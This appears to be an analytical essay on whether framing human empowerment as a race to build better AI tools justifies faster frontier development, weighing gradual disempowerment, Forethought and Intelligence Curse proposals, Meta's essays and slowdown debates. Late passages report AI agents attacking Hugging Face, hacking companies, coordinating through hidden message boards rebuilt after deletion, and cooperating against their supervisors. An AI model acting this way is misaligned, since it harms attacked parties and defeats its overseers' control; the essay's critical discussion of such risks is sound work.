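# Does framing human empowerment as a race to build better tools justify faster frontier AI?

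## What the empowerment race is, and what its critics charge

Some writers and AI companies describe the loss of human influence to artificial intelligence as a race in which tools that make people more capable must arrive before, or outpace, systems that make people unnecessary. Critics charge that this framing gives developers a reason to build frontier AI faster and draws attention away from regulation, redistribution and slowing down. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the training that produces the next ones.

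### Gradual disempowerment

The worry behind the race is that people could lose their influence over the world without anyone seizing power. Most earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk dealt with deliberate misuse or with an abrupt takeover by a system pursuing its own aims. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process in which AI replaces human participation in the economy, the state and culture step by step. Each system may do exactly what its owner asks, and people still end up unable to steer society as a whole.

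The argument starts from why large institutions give ordinary people roughly what they want, to the extent that they do. People exert some deliberate control by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. On this account, though, it matters more that institutions cannot run without people. Firms need workers, and what workers buy with their wages guides what firms make. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can withhold effort or refuse orders, and that need gave states a motive to build schools and extend political rights. Ideas also need people to hold them, so a creed that ruins its followers tends to disappear.

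If AI replaces workers because it is cheaper, wages stop being households' main source of income, and households matter less as customers. If taxes on AI profits fund the state and machines do the work of its police and officials, a government has less reason to invest in its citizens and less reason to fear them. The closest existing case is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or other resources instead of from taxing its population, and so tends to be less responsive to that population.

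Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice this and stop it, partly because of competition. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions falls behind one that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from other states. They also argue that fixing a problem in one part of society can strain another. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, households can afford to live, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them.

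In the milder version of disempowerment, people stay rich while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks. In the severe version, they cannot meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, and dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to that.

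One of several objections to this argument concerns ownership. In an interview on gradual disempowerment, the podcast host Rob Wiblin suggested that if people own all the AIs, the profits flow back to people, who would then be richer and in a sense more powerful than ever. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the premise in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects owners to let their systems act on their own because that is more efficient, and he expects those who do to outcompete those who refuse. His forecast could be wrong in fields where customers or courts insist that a person be responsible. But the ownership objection also doesn't account for people who own very little.

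The same blogger thinks the tie between taxation and representation matters less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. He writes that ordinary people already have little influence, and that what they have rests on their ability to stop working or rebel. If he is right, their argument loses one supporting reason, but its conclusion still holds because AI would weaken both of those threats too.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises the deeper objection that in the gradual scenarios, every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, organised groups have often resisted and redirected new technologies, and Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI well before any such slide ends. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they give reasons to think competition will wear it down,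 but they don't demonstrate that it will. The disagreement matters for the race because if organised politics can change the course of AI, people have a source of influence besides better tools.

### One diagnosis, several remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose a mix of software and rules to strengthen human influence. They want faster and more representative democratic processes, and a requirement that AI systems or their outputs stay understandable to people in fields such as law and science. They also want AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests at machine speed, better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining, and institutions that would hold up once human labour no longer matters.

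"Gradual Disempowerment" also discusses direct limits: mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI ownership of assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenues. The paper expects these to serve mostly as stopgaps, because each one gives up some economic value, which creates a motive to evade it, and because a country that adopts them alone may fall behind. It acknowledges that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment". thezvi is even more pessimistic and expects the world to try versions of most of these ideas without solving the central problem.

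Other writers accept the same diagnosis but propose different remedies. *Position* (2026) argues for passing a "token tax" on AI early, before governments lose all incentive to look after citizens. The online essay series *Intelligence Curse* mainly favours technology, particularly AI that "differentially augments rather than automates humans", though it also wants more democratic institutions. Someone convinced that gradual disempowerment is coming must therefore still decide whether to write software, pass a tax or do both.

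### The race and its two sides

The empowerment race is a way of describing the AI transition as a contest between empowering tools and displacing systems. Empowering tools are AI applications meant to expand what people can do, understand or decide, alone or together, such as a tutor or a program that helps two hostile parties find a settlement. Displacing systems do the work, or make the decisions, through which people had influence.

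Versions of the picture differ in scope. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that Mark Zuckerberg signed in August 2026, says the economic outcome depends on the balance between automation and individual empowerment. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) aims more narrowly to get particular risk-reducing tools before the capabilities that create the risks. This is a form of differential development, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones, slowing dangerous ones, or both. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the name d/acc to a related programme of speeding up defensive and decentralising technologies in particular.

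The term "AI race" also refers to two other contests. Countries, above all the United States and China, compete for the lead in AI, and developers compete to build general AI first. According to Tech Policy Press' *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy*, AI companies now routinely merge these two when they lobby for less oversight. Both differ from the empowerment race, because a country could build the most capable models before any rival while its own citizens lost influence over their government and their work.

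Telling empowering tools from displacing systems is harder than the definitions suggest, because the difference lies in how a system affects people's influence, and one product can both increase and reduce it. Jeremy Daly, a consultant who helps companies adopt AI, observes in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, his reply to Zuckerberg, that a model which helps a worker make something can also help an employer do without the worker. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives a less obvious case. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If working with the assistant shifts a team's output away from the values that people working alone would express, and the team wins anyway because it is faster, important work drifts away from human values even though people are still involved in it.

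According to a view discussed in Wiblin's interview, ordinary competition can turn into a race to the bottom even when everyone's personal AI is perfectly loyal to them. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research question. This is a problem for anyone who wants to back one side of the race, because they need to know in advance which products belong to it.

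### Three claims inside one charge

The critics' charge sounds like a single accusation. It contains three, and each needs its own evidence:

- Legitimation: the race picture supplies a reason that makes faster frontier development look acceptable or even required.
- Spillover: work on empowering tools itself advances frontier AI, through techniques, money, talent or demand.
- Crowding out: the promise of tools lowers attention to, or support for, regulation, redistribution or slowing down.

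Daly makes both the legitimation and the crowding-out charges. In his view, Zuckerberg offers a false choice between superintelligence in a few hands and superintelligence that Meta distributes, and leaves out liability for harm, independent audits and the regulation of high-risk uses. Daly writes that if a machine that cures all disease is a few years away, another gas plant and another delayed regulation seem reasonable, and that "the fantasy doesn't need to arrive to be useful." This is a sharp reading of one company's essay, but it is weaker evidence about the general view of empowerment as a race, which people who aren't building data centres also hold. Daly also doesn't try to show that anyone's support for regulation fell.

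He does not argue for spillover. The most careful short treatment of it is *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, who favour building tools. They think some applications, such as automated negotiation, are peripheral to core AI progress and would have very little net effect on its pace. Others, such as tools that automate research in one field, could speed up the automation of research elsewhere, which they would consider a drawback.

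Any of these claims could be true even if the other two were false. A company might publicly praise empowerment and still build at the pace its investors set. Negotiation software from a small charity might add to the general excitement and draw money into AI, even if nobody at the charity thought in terms of a race. Voters who expect an excellent personal assistant might lose interest in redistribution even if frontier development does not speed up.

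Legitimation is the easiest of the three to misjudge, because people tend to mistake it for a claim about causes. Suppose a family buys a very large car because they like very large cars, and when the neighbours ask, the parents mention the children's safety. Safety did not cause the purchase, but mentioning it made the purchase look responsible, and a neighbour who had meant to complain about the parking let the matter drop. The reason may also be sound, though the neighbours don't know whether it is.

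The same holds for AI. Even if profit or rivalry were proven to set the pace of development, the race picture could still legitimize that pace. Nor does a company's talk of empowerment prove that the talk sped anything up. The Cosmos Institute sees a parallel in appeals to inevitability. Writing against Mechanize, a company that holds that full automation is both inevitable and desirable, it objects to the idea that nobody is at fault for accelerating a harmful technology that was coming anyway. Knowing the motives behind AI development would not settle whether a reason that legitimizes it is also a good reason.

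### From better tools to a faster frontier

Set motives aside, then, and take the race at face value. As a case for speed, it runs like this:

1. People will lose influence unless empowering tools arrive before displacing systems.
2. So people need better tools soon.
3. So the frontier must move faster.

The last step does not follow from the one before it without at least two more premises: that a shortage of capable models is what holds the tools back, and that a faster frontier helps the tools more than it helps the displacing systems. The race depends on the gap between their arrival times, and speeding up the frontier may move both.

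Suppose models good enough for a certain tool are two years away, and people then need one more year to build the tool and learn to use it. If systems that could replace those people are four years away, people would have the tool in use a year before their replacements arrived. If frontier progress were twice as fast, the models would arrive after one year and the replacements after two. People would still need a year to build the tool and learn to use it, so the tool's lead would fall from one year to zero.

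The answer changes if the tool needs more advanced models than the replacements do. The tool then starts out behind, and a faster frontier shortens the time people go without it. The tool can also gain ground without changing the pace of frontier development. Forethought recommends work on data, interfaces and readiness to adopt. In the original example, halving the year of building and learning would extend the tool's lead from twelve months to eighteen.

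## The argument for building empowering tools under competition

The best-developed case for tools concerns that year of building and learning between when a model becomes good enough and when people rely on what it can do. Two pairs of writers made the case in 2025. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how people might prepare for advanced AI. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine wrote *The Intelligence Curse* and then tried to act on it by running a company. Both pairs expect AI developers to keep competing and ask what anyone can usefully do in the meantime.

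### Getting the right tools early

The Forethought authors regard rapid AI progress as the greatest source of existential risk today, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. They look for AI applications that would help people get through this period. They suggest tools for judgement, for coordination and for particular dangers, because a group facing a threat has to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out.

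Tools for judgement include forecasting systems and automatic fact-checkers. Two governments that distrust each other's analysts might both accept a forecast from a system with a long record of accuracy. Coordination tools include negotiation software that uses each side's confidential position to look for a deal, and automated arms inspectors that check compliance without revealing anything else they see. Tools for particular dangers would do AI safety research, protect powerful models from theft, or detect a new pathogen early enough to contain it.

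Even advocates of coordination tools worry that a small group could use them to gain power over everyone else, and that someone could use them to extort people by making a binding commitment to carry out a threat.

A charity that wants negotiation software to arrive sooner could write a test that scores the agreements a model reaches, so that developers can train against the score. It could also collect good examples for the training. It could build scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it perform a particular task. It could persuade a company or a government to reserve computing power for negotiation. Or it could work on design, privacy and reputation, so that a foreign ministry would be willing to try the tool. The charity can do much of this before any model is good enough, so that people can use the tool as soon as one is.

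Forethought thinks nobody could bring an important application forward by decades, because companies will build whatever is profitable. The gain might be a few weeks or months for fashionable and profitable products, but many months or even years for tools that few customers would pay for.

Finishing a defensive tool a few months sooner could be enough to have it ready before the threat arrives. Suppose a model that can help an amateur design a dangerous virus comes out in June, and DNA suppliers will have software to recognise such designs in August. For two months, nothing would catch orders for the virus's DNA. If someone finished the software three months early, it would be running in May, before the model came out.

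Even gains of this size may disappear. A foundation that pays for a tool may only displace a company that would have built it. A new generation of models can also make earlier work useless, as deep learning did to older translation software. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt discuss both problems and recommend choosing tools that the market neglects and preferring work, such as good datasets, that outlasts any one model. This makes their case more selective than it first looks, because it supports building a treaty-inspection tool that no customer has ordered much more than it supports speeding up a personal assistant that several large companies already compete to sell.

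### Speeding up the tool or delaying the danger

Someone who wants the screening software to arrive before the dangerous model could try to speed up the software or delay the model. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt usually prefer to speed up the software, because they think this is more cooperative and because one actor can do it alone.

They use "more cooperative" to mean that it makes fewer enemies. Many people are working in good faith to advance powerful technologies, and delay has real downsides, so trying to slow them down creates conflict. They think nearly everyone would welcome faster progress on beneficial applications.

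That last claim is too optimistic, because empowering tools would also meet opposition. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes a tool that tracks how reliable people's past statements were and attaches a warning to those with bad records. Politicians and commentators who expect a warning have reason to fight it. Institutions will also be annoyed by tools that let citizens hold them to account in fine detail. Such tools probably face less opposition than a ban on training large models would, but they redistribute power, and people tend to object to losing it.

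The argument about acting alone is stronger. A technology exists once a single team has made it work, however many others held back. If a campaigner talks one investor out of a risky project, another can step in, and AI developers have strong incentives to push forward. This also helps people who build tools, because they can start without a consensus. Forethought adds that many people can build tools in parallel, whereas people who go into politics often compete for a few important levers.

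However, some tools that one party can build alone are useful only if others take part. One person can benefit from a good forecasting system, but a treaty-inspection tool is useless until rival states have signed a treaty and agreed to admit it, and negotiation software needs a second party. Coordination tools like these matter most for reaching any agreement on the pace of AI. A party that builds them alone still has to get its rivals to cooperate, though the tools may well make that political problem smaller.

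Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt write that slowing risky developments "should be part of the portfolio", but they consider it less promising and less neglected than speeding up protective tools. Few people work in a neglected field, so one more person makes a larger difference. Their judgement is therefore about where the next researcher or donation should go. They recommended that around 30% of the people working on existential risk start working on tools straight away, and thought that more than half might do so later. Someone could accept all of this and still believe that a well-run slowdown would be the best outcome.

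### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine also argue for building tools, but they start from the resource curse, the same pattern as in the rentier states. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to end up with worse institutions, and Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect wherever it replaces labour.

Drago and Laine grant that culture and institutions can resist incentives for a long time but, like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect competition between states to wear that resistance down. They take a historical example from MacInnes and colleagues, the change from bronze to iron. Bronze made excellent weapons but was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Once smiths could work iron, rulers could arm much of the population, power spread out and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine infer that people can durably push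 society in a better direction by building different technologies.

The iron example is good evidence that weapons technology affected who held power. But smiths did not adopt iron to spread power, so it provides little evidence about whether people can choose a technology for its political effects and make it win.

Their remedy is to "avert, diffuse, democratize". Averting means preventing catastrophes from misuse or from AI systems that escape control, mostly with defensive technology of the sort d/acc also favours. They want ultraviolet light in ventilation systems to kill pathogens and AI that rewrites old, insecure software. They also want AI control, a set of methods for keeping a system from doing damage even if its aims are bad.

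Diffusing AI means spreading AI that makes workers more productive, along with the ability to own and run it. A small firm might train a model further on its own records, so that what its staff know about local customers earns money for the firm instead of for a distant AI lab. Drago and Laine want the period in which a person with AI outperforms AI alone to last as long as possible. During that time, states and companies still need people, more people gain a stake in the AI economy, and voters can debate what comes next. They think the intelligence curse would be much worse if a society noticed full automation and went through it within one election cycle.

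The length of that period is a weak point in the argument. In 2025 Drago and Laine expected it to last at least a few years. Using measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, they calculated that it would take almost seven years for systems to be able to complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the length of task AI systems can manage doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), puts the doubling time at 4.2 months for METR's 80% measure. If Drago and Laine assumed the slower rate, the faster one cuts their seven years to about four. They allowed for faster progress, and they expect vague work that depends on context to take longer to automate than well-defined software tasks. Still, the tools have less time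 to take effect than the essays supposed.

Drago and Laine concede that augmentation is not a permanent fix. They also warn that it may increase inequality by raising the rewards for exceptional talent, which would make redistribution more important. This is partly why they want to democratize, or tie institutions more closely to the people they serve. They favor software that gives politicians a detailed understanding of what voters think, and AI auditors that can check the private records of governments and companies without disclosing them.

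They also ask for a good deal of ordinary legislation:

- large government programmes for defensive technology, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce Covid vaccines quickly;
- compulsory customer checks at DNA synthesis companies, and a ban on creating pathogens with pandemic potential in the lab;
- a ban on AI systems owning assets or shares, or serving as senior executives or directors;
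- campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures;
- preparations to share AI's profits, perhaps through a public fund that owns stakes in highly automated companies and pays citizens directly.

On paper, then, the tools come with regulation and redistribution attached.

### Why Drago and Laine oppose a pause

Proponents of this argument oppose locking down AI laboratories, pausing AI or putting it under one authority. They believe all three measures would put dramatic power in the hands of a few, and they fear a small group that controls AI and no longer needs anyone else.

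Drago and Laine object, for example, to a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI for a global body that could decide when anyone may train a model above one billion parameters (smaller than GPT-2), even if individual countries object. PauseAI itself concedes that centralising AI might make takeover risks worse. Drago and Laine also object to Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for a locked-down national AI project. They compare such schemes to the temporary dictatorship that Marxist-Leninist theory prescribed, which was supposed to wither away but instead gave Stalin his power.

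They thought these policies were politically infeasible in 2025 but expected that some kinds of disaster would change that. They expected a rush to centralise if a terrorist used AI to kill many people, or if an AI system tried to do so by itself. If a rival country caused the disaster, they expected the victim to speed up its own AI development. They argue that people who value liberty should therefore work on defensive technology, because preventing a catastrophe keeps it from becoming an excuse for emergency powers.

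The argument is serious, and it is stronger against a national project, where a single government would hold the most powerful technology in the world, than against a limit that several states impose on one another. If the United States and China each agreed not to train models above a certain size and let the other side inspect its data centres, the inspectors would need real authority, but they would not own a powerful AI, and neither government would gain sole control of one. The agreement would still create a power to forbid training, and Drago and Laine cite historical research on how governments keep what they acquire in a crisis. The design of a slowdown therefore matters a great deal, because their objection doesn't apply to every design.

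Their own policies also need enforcement, and a government that inspects DNA orders and removes AI systems from company boards has to be fairly strong. In a note, they accept that some restrictions on AI, such as limiting what totalitarian states can get, help prevent dangerous concentrations of power. Limiting those states would require several countries to act together. If those restrictions are worth the risk of abuse, then the benefits of limiting frontier training should also be weighed against that risk.

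### What competition proves about slowing down

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes that slowing this technology to gain time would likely be good if there were an elegant way to do it, but that "in the absence of a coordinated, global slowdown" powerful systems keep coming. This competitive premise is a fair description of the present, but it doesn't support the stronger claim people often hear in it, that nobody can slow AI down.

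A shopkeeper who closes on Sundays loses customers to the shop next door, and this competition keeps one shop from closing alone. Shopkeepers in many towns still got Sundays off, because a law closed all the shops at once. Whether such a law was possible depended on things other than competition, such as whether the council could tell which shops were open.

The premise that others will fill the gap likewise gives a good reason to doubt that restraint by one company or investor will change much. That reason is stronger when more others can step in, so it applies more to investors than to frontier developers, because far more people can fund a start-up than can train a frontier model. Applied to an agreement among all the main developers and their governments, the premise shows only that someone would have to negotiate and enforce it.

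Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt appear to agree. They argue for acting alone on the grounds that local attempts at slowing tend to fail. One use they give for coordination tools is helping the world to go slowly enough with AI that people can be justifiably confident it is safe. In February 2026, Forethought proposed trusted monitoring systems that would let rivals make deals that depend on very sensitive information. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* likewise expects secure AI to improve monitoring greatly. If these tools worked, they would remove one of the main obstacles to a slowdown. In this version of the argument, building tools and slowing down support each other.

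Drago and Laine make a better argument against relying on agreement in *The Intelligence Curse*. They predict that AI will replace labour before the technology for large-scale coordination is ready, and before institutions could use it. They conclude that it would be unwise to bet the future on coordination alone, which is a much weaker claim than that coordination is impossible. Their prediction also rests on treating the speed of the frontier as fixed. If governments slowed the systems that replace labour, the tools for coordination would have longer to catch up. A slower frontier could also bring the benefits that Drago and Laine expect from keeping people economically relevant for longer, such as time for debate and for political movements to form. They disagree with supporters of a slowdown mostly about the means, and in particular about how much power a slowdown would put in a few hands.

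Events in 2026 bear on how promising a slowdown is. Clark reports that about 1,337 people, including senior staff from all the major Western AI laboratories, signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress. Newton's *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (October 2026) describes executives, officials and non-profit leaders at a Berkeley conference debating limits on how capable a model may be. Newton attributes the new urgency partly to an attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) traces the attack to OpenAI's own agents.

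None of this is an agreement, and Clark's list of laboratories includes no Chinese ones. But it is consistent with people at competing companies being willing to slow down if their rivals did too. If they wanted to race regardless, there would be little basis for a treaty. The judgement that slowing is the less promising option dates from March 2025 and looks weaker now. Many more people are now talking about slowing, so the accompanying judgement that it is less neglected looks stronger.

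### What they claim about the speed of the frontier

Neither pair of writers calls for frontier AI to advance faster. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt count this as a drawback. They want developers to direct more of their existing computing power to key applications early. In Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), they and Oly Sourbut consider a path on which AI has little effect on the world until a breakthrough sets off an abrupt intelligence explosion, in which AI automates AI research. They call this path unusually perilous and suggest speeding up changes that are peripheral to progress towards superintelligence, so that the world can coordinate better before the explosion. If the path turned out to be unavoidable, they think preparing a coordinated slowdown might be worth trying.

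Drago and Laine go further. They reject the idea that the only choice is to slow technology down or speed it up, and they oppose "the shortest route to full AI substitution of all human labor". They want developers to put less effort into autonomous agents and more into tools that leave goals and decisions to people. They also describe a different race, between people who are retraining and AI laboratories that are fixing their models' remaining weaknesses, in which faster frontier progress helps the laboratories.

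A company that wants to build faster could still use the essays to support its position. Drago and Laine argue at length against pausing, and they want powerful AI to be cheap, widespread and often open for anyone to download. The company could easily make a respectable argument for pressing on by quoting those pages and leaving out the ones about lengthening the period in which people are needed, but that would misuse the essays.

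The defenders' work since then has been modest compared with the ambitions of the texts. Forethought's 2026 series sketches nineteen tools that Forethought hopes others will build. The Future of Life Foundation said that work on coordination and reasoning could be decisive in averting existential risk, but its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, held in the summer and early autumn of 2025, offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for only twelve weeks of pilot projects.

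Drago and Laine's company, Workshop Labs, tried to help people pass their skills on to private AI systems under their own control. It has since joined Thinking Machines, the AI company led by Mira Murati, where both men now work. According to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026), Thinking Machines had grown from about 30 employees to roughly 120 in a year by March. When it announced the Nvidia deal, the company also reaffirmed its focus on tools that work directly with people rather than on full automation. That focus matches Drago and Laine's essays, but a very large chip order for one company is harder to reconcile with their hope of spreading AI among many small owners.

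Drago and Laine cited Cursor, a coding assistant, as proof that a product can succeed with the person in charge, but Cursor too has lost its independence since SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought it. OpenAI then announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026) that it intends to cut off Cursor's access to OpenAI models, and proposed 12 November as the date. A tool built on other companies' frontier models can keep its users in charge of their code only while those companies agree to supply it.

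## The argument that empowering people requires a faster frontier

In two essays, Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, presents AI as a choice between tools that empower individuals and systems that replace or rule them. In the second, he concludes that American companies should build and release frontier AI with as little delay as possible.

### The two essays

The first, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, came out on 30 July 2025 and is about 600 words. Zuckerberg wants to give everyone their own superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He says unnamed others in the industry would instead automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". He expects the rest of the decade to determine whether superintelligence becomes a tool for empowerment or a force for replacing much of society. He asks nothing of governments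 and promises to be careful about which models Meta releases for anyone to download.

In *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas*, Karpf (2025) found almost no substance in the text and looked for a motive instead. Meta's data on the behaviour of billions of users gives it an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic if AI becomes personal. Karpf thinks Zuckerberg believes above all that his company should win whichever technology race is on.

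The second essay, dated 10 August 2026, is ten times as long and, unlike the first, contains an argument. In a shorter version published in the Wall Street Journal in July, Zuckerberg wrote that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it" (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). He told Alex Heath of Sources that he was publishing now because Meta was close to having much stronger models and he wanted people to know his values first.

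Zuckerberg doesn't number his steps, but the argument of Meta's August essay runs roughly as follows:

1. How people fare depends on whether automation advances faster than individuals gain new capabilities.
2. The leading labs set that balance. Most labs build AI for companies and governments, while Meta builds it for individuals.
3. People's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be good to everyone. If everyone has one, people and institutions can check each other, as they do in a democracy.
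4. A lab that wants to empower individuals therefore has to be among the leaders.
5. Once AI can improve itself, any lab that gives this work little computing power falls behind. The empowering labs need enough data centres to keep up and still devote most of their capacity to people's own goals.
6. Foreign labs are close behind, and a lab that keeps its best models to itself gains power over everyone else. American labs should therefore release their models without delay.

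### The lawyer and the hacker

Zuckerberg supports the claim about checks with thought experiments. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even with a bad case. But if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, when the richer side can usually hire the better lawyer. A tenant could face a landlord's law firm on equal terms. The example is powerful because it shows that restricting access would preserve an existing unfairness.

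The same goes for computer security. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, the owner of each system could find and close its holes first. A scheme that gives strong models only to a few approved defenders will probably never reach a dentist's office or a small-town water company. Zuckerberg also expects AI eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure, meaning that someone can prove it is free of whole classes of flaw, which even an attacker with a more capable AI then couldn't exploit.

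These are good arguments against a monopoly, but they don't support building AI faster. They compare one owner with universal ownership, and the result is the same whether everyone gets the lawyer in 2028 or 2032. The tenant loses something by waiting four more years, but a government could give tenants and landlords equal access to today's models without anyone training a better one.

Equal access also doesn't guarantee equal power. Meta plans to offer free versions and auction extra computing power. Zuckerberg writes that defenders against crime will have the advantage because more computing power will let them get more intelligence out of the same models. The landlord's law firm could gain the same advantage over the tenant. The tenant might still be better off than today if extra computing power soon stops improving a legal argument, but Zuckerberg doesn't show that it does.

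Timing matters more for security. Attackers can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need weeks to test and install security fixes. Zuckerberg accepts a version of this point, since he wants the government to start securing critical systems before a model is released.

### What Meta asks for and what it concedes

Zuckerberg wants the US government to:

- make it quicker to build power plants, data centres and chip supply;
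- avoid any policy that slows American model releases "even by a month";
- accept early copies of models still in training, called checkpoints, along with engineers from the labs, so that officials can prepare without holding up the release;
- keep the export controls that limit foreign labs' access to advanced chips;
- ease restrictions on training data and protect distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

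He also makes some concessions. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them, and he would like an industry-wide version. He accepts that if American labs extend their lead by more than a few months, taking more time over new risks may be safer. He also thinks the labs should coordinate and adjust if a self-improving AI shows any sign of harmful behaviour.

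The board's new power is worth having, but Zuckerberg acknowledges that he controls the company, and a founder with most of the votes can usually replace directors who refuse him. The concession about time is weaker than it sounds because it ties the amount of caution to how far behind competitors are, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A lab with a dangerous model and a two-week lead would get no extra time under this rule, although it might need it most.

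In *Superintelligence is a dragon*, his reply in Platformer, Casey Newton observes that these proposals match Meta's commercial interests. Export controls hold back Chinese competitors, looser data rules would help Meta in lawsuits over its training data, and distillation would let it learn from labs that are ahead. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, also mentions Meta's lobbying against state AI laws. Meta's interest in the proposals is a good reason to check the argument closely, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

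### Whether Meta's lead would favour individuals

According to Zuckerberg, computing power will always be finite, so people will spend it on inventing valuable things instead of automating existing jobs. But Meta plans to auction its capacity, and bidders will pay for whatever earns them the most. A company will replace its accounts department if that saves more than a new product would earn. Scarcity prevents companies from automating everything at once, but it doesn't protect any particular job. Newton makes a point similar to Daly's, that invention and automation go together for businesses.

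The claim that Meta serves individuals while its rivals serve institutions has also become harder to maintain. Meta has set up a division to sell AI tools to other businesses, and it will charge individuals for its more advanced models. The early use of Muse, Meta's free personal agent, does support Zuckerberg's description of his company. Infobae's *Meta ve en Muse el impulsor de la superinteligencia personal* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people had activated Muse within about two months of its launch, and that a quarter of them used it daily.

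Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg about open models, which anyone can download and modify. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Lane says people need shared access to them because AI can help attackers break into voting systems and benefits infrastructure. He disagrees about Meta's role, saying that if everyone used AI that Meta had designed, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open.

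Lane's objection goes too far, because someone who runs an open model on their own computer benefits from it and can change it without asking Meta. The objection applies better to a personal agent on Meta's servers that manages a user's health, money and friendships. Zuckerberg promises a private mode that even Meta cannot see into. That would limit what Meta learns, but Meta would still set the prices and choose the model.

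Lane hopes for as much competition as possible, and Zuckerberg's theory also supports competition. If safety comes from many parties checking each other, people need several good suppliers, and it doesn't much matter which one leads. Zuckerberg writes that several frontier labs with different values would improve the balance. That is a reason to keep Meta in the market, but it doesn't show that the whole market should move faster.

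Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, rejects the idea that superintelligence is an empowering tool. He told Chan and Ortutay that Meta's path is "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment". He prefers controllable AI tools and wants governments to arrange a pause. He points out that AI models, including one of Meta's, have recently hacked other companies, and asks why anyone thinks they could control something far more capable. If nobody can control superintelligence, giving people billions of copies of it would not empower them.

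Aguirre's conclusion is a forecast, and it doesn't apply to an agent that plans recipes. But Zuckerberg concedes much of it when he writes that a self-improving AI is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". He also wants Meta to give such a system enough computing power to stay competitive. So the lab that is supposed to empower people would also have to run a system that people do not direct.

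### Spreading power and keeping control

Newton's main objection in Platformer is that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of who has power, when it is also a question of whether anyone can control the systems. Zuckerberg says in Axios' *Zuckerberg* that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks others talk about. Recent events support Newton's objection. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack used secret message boards to coordinate their hacking, and set the boards up again after the company deleted them.

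The AI agents in that episode also cooperated against their supervisors, which is limited evidence against the idea that agents would keep each other in check. It is limited because those agents all came from one company, while Zuckerberg relies on agents with different owners and different values. Still, he needs some reason to think that such agents would compete with each other when cooperating suited them better.

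Zuckerberg also offers a reassurance about alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend. He reasons that people won't hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, someone will have solved alignment with individuals' interests.

However, adoption shows that people trust a product, and they can be wrong to trust it. Billions of people use Facebook and Instagram. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay some $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general that it had misled consumers about potential harms to children and teenagers. The settlement doesn't prove the claims, but years of use by billions of people hadn't shown whether the products were safe. An agent that faithfully serves its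 user can also do great harm to others, for example by helping the user make a poison.

Newton asks how Zuckerberg's plan would deal with a harm that people can't correct afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. Competition and democracy work largely by correcting mistakes. Customers can leave a bank that treats them badly, and voters can remove a government that does the same. These checks only work if people get another chance to choose after the harm. In the lawyer and hacker examples, the defender can also use the attacker's tool straight away. But if one person in a town uses AI to design a virus, having the same AI doesn't make the neighbours immune.

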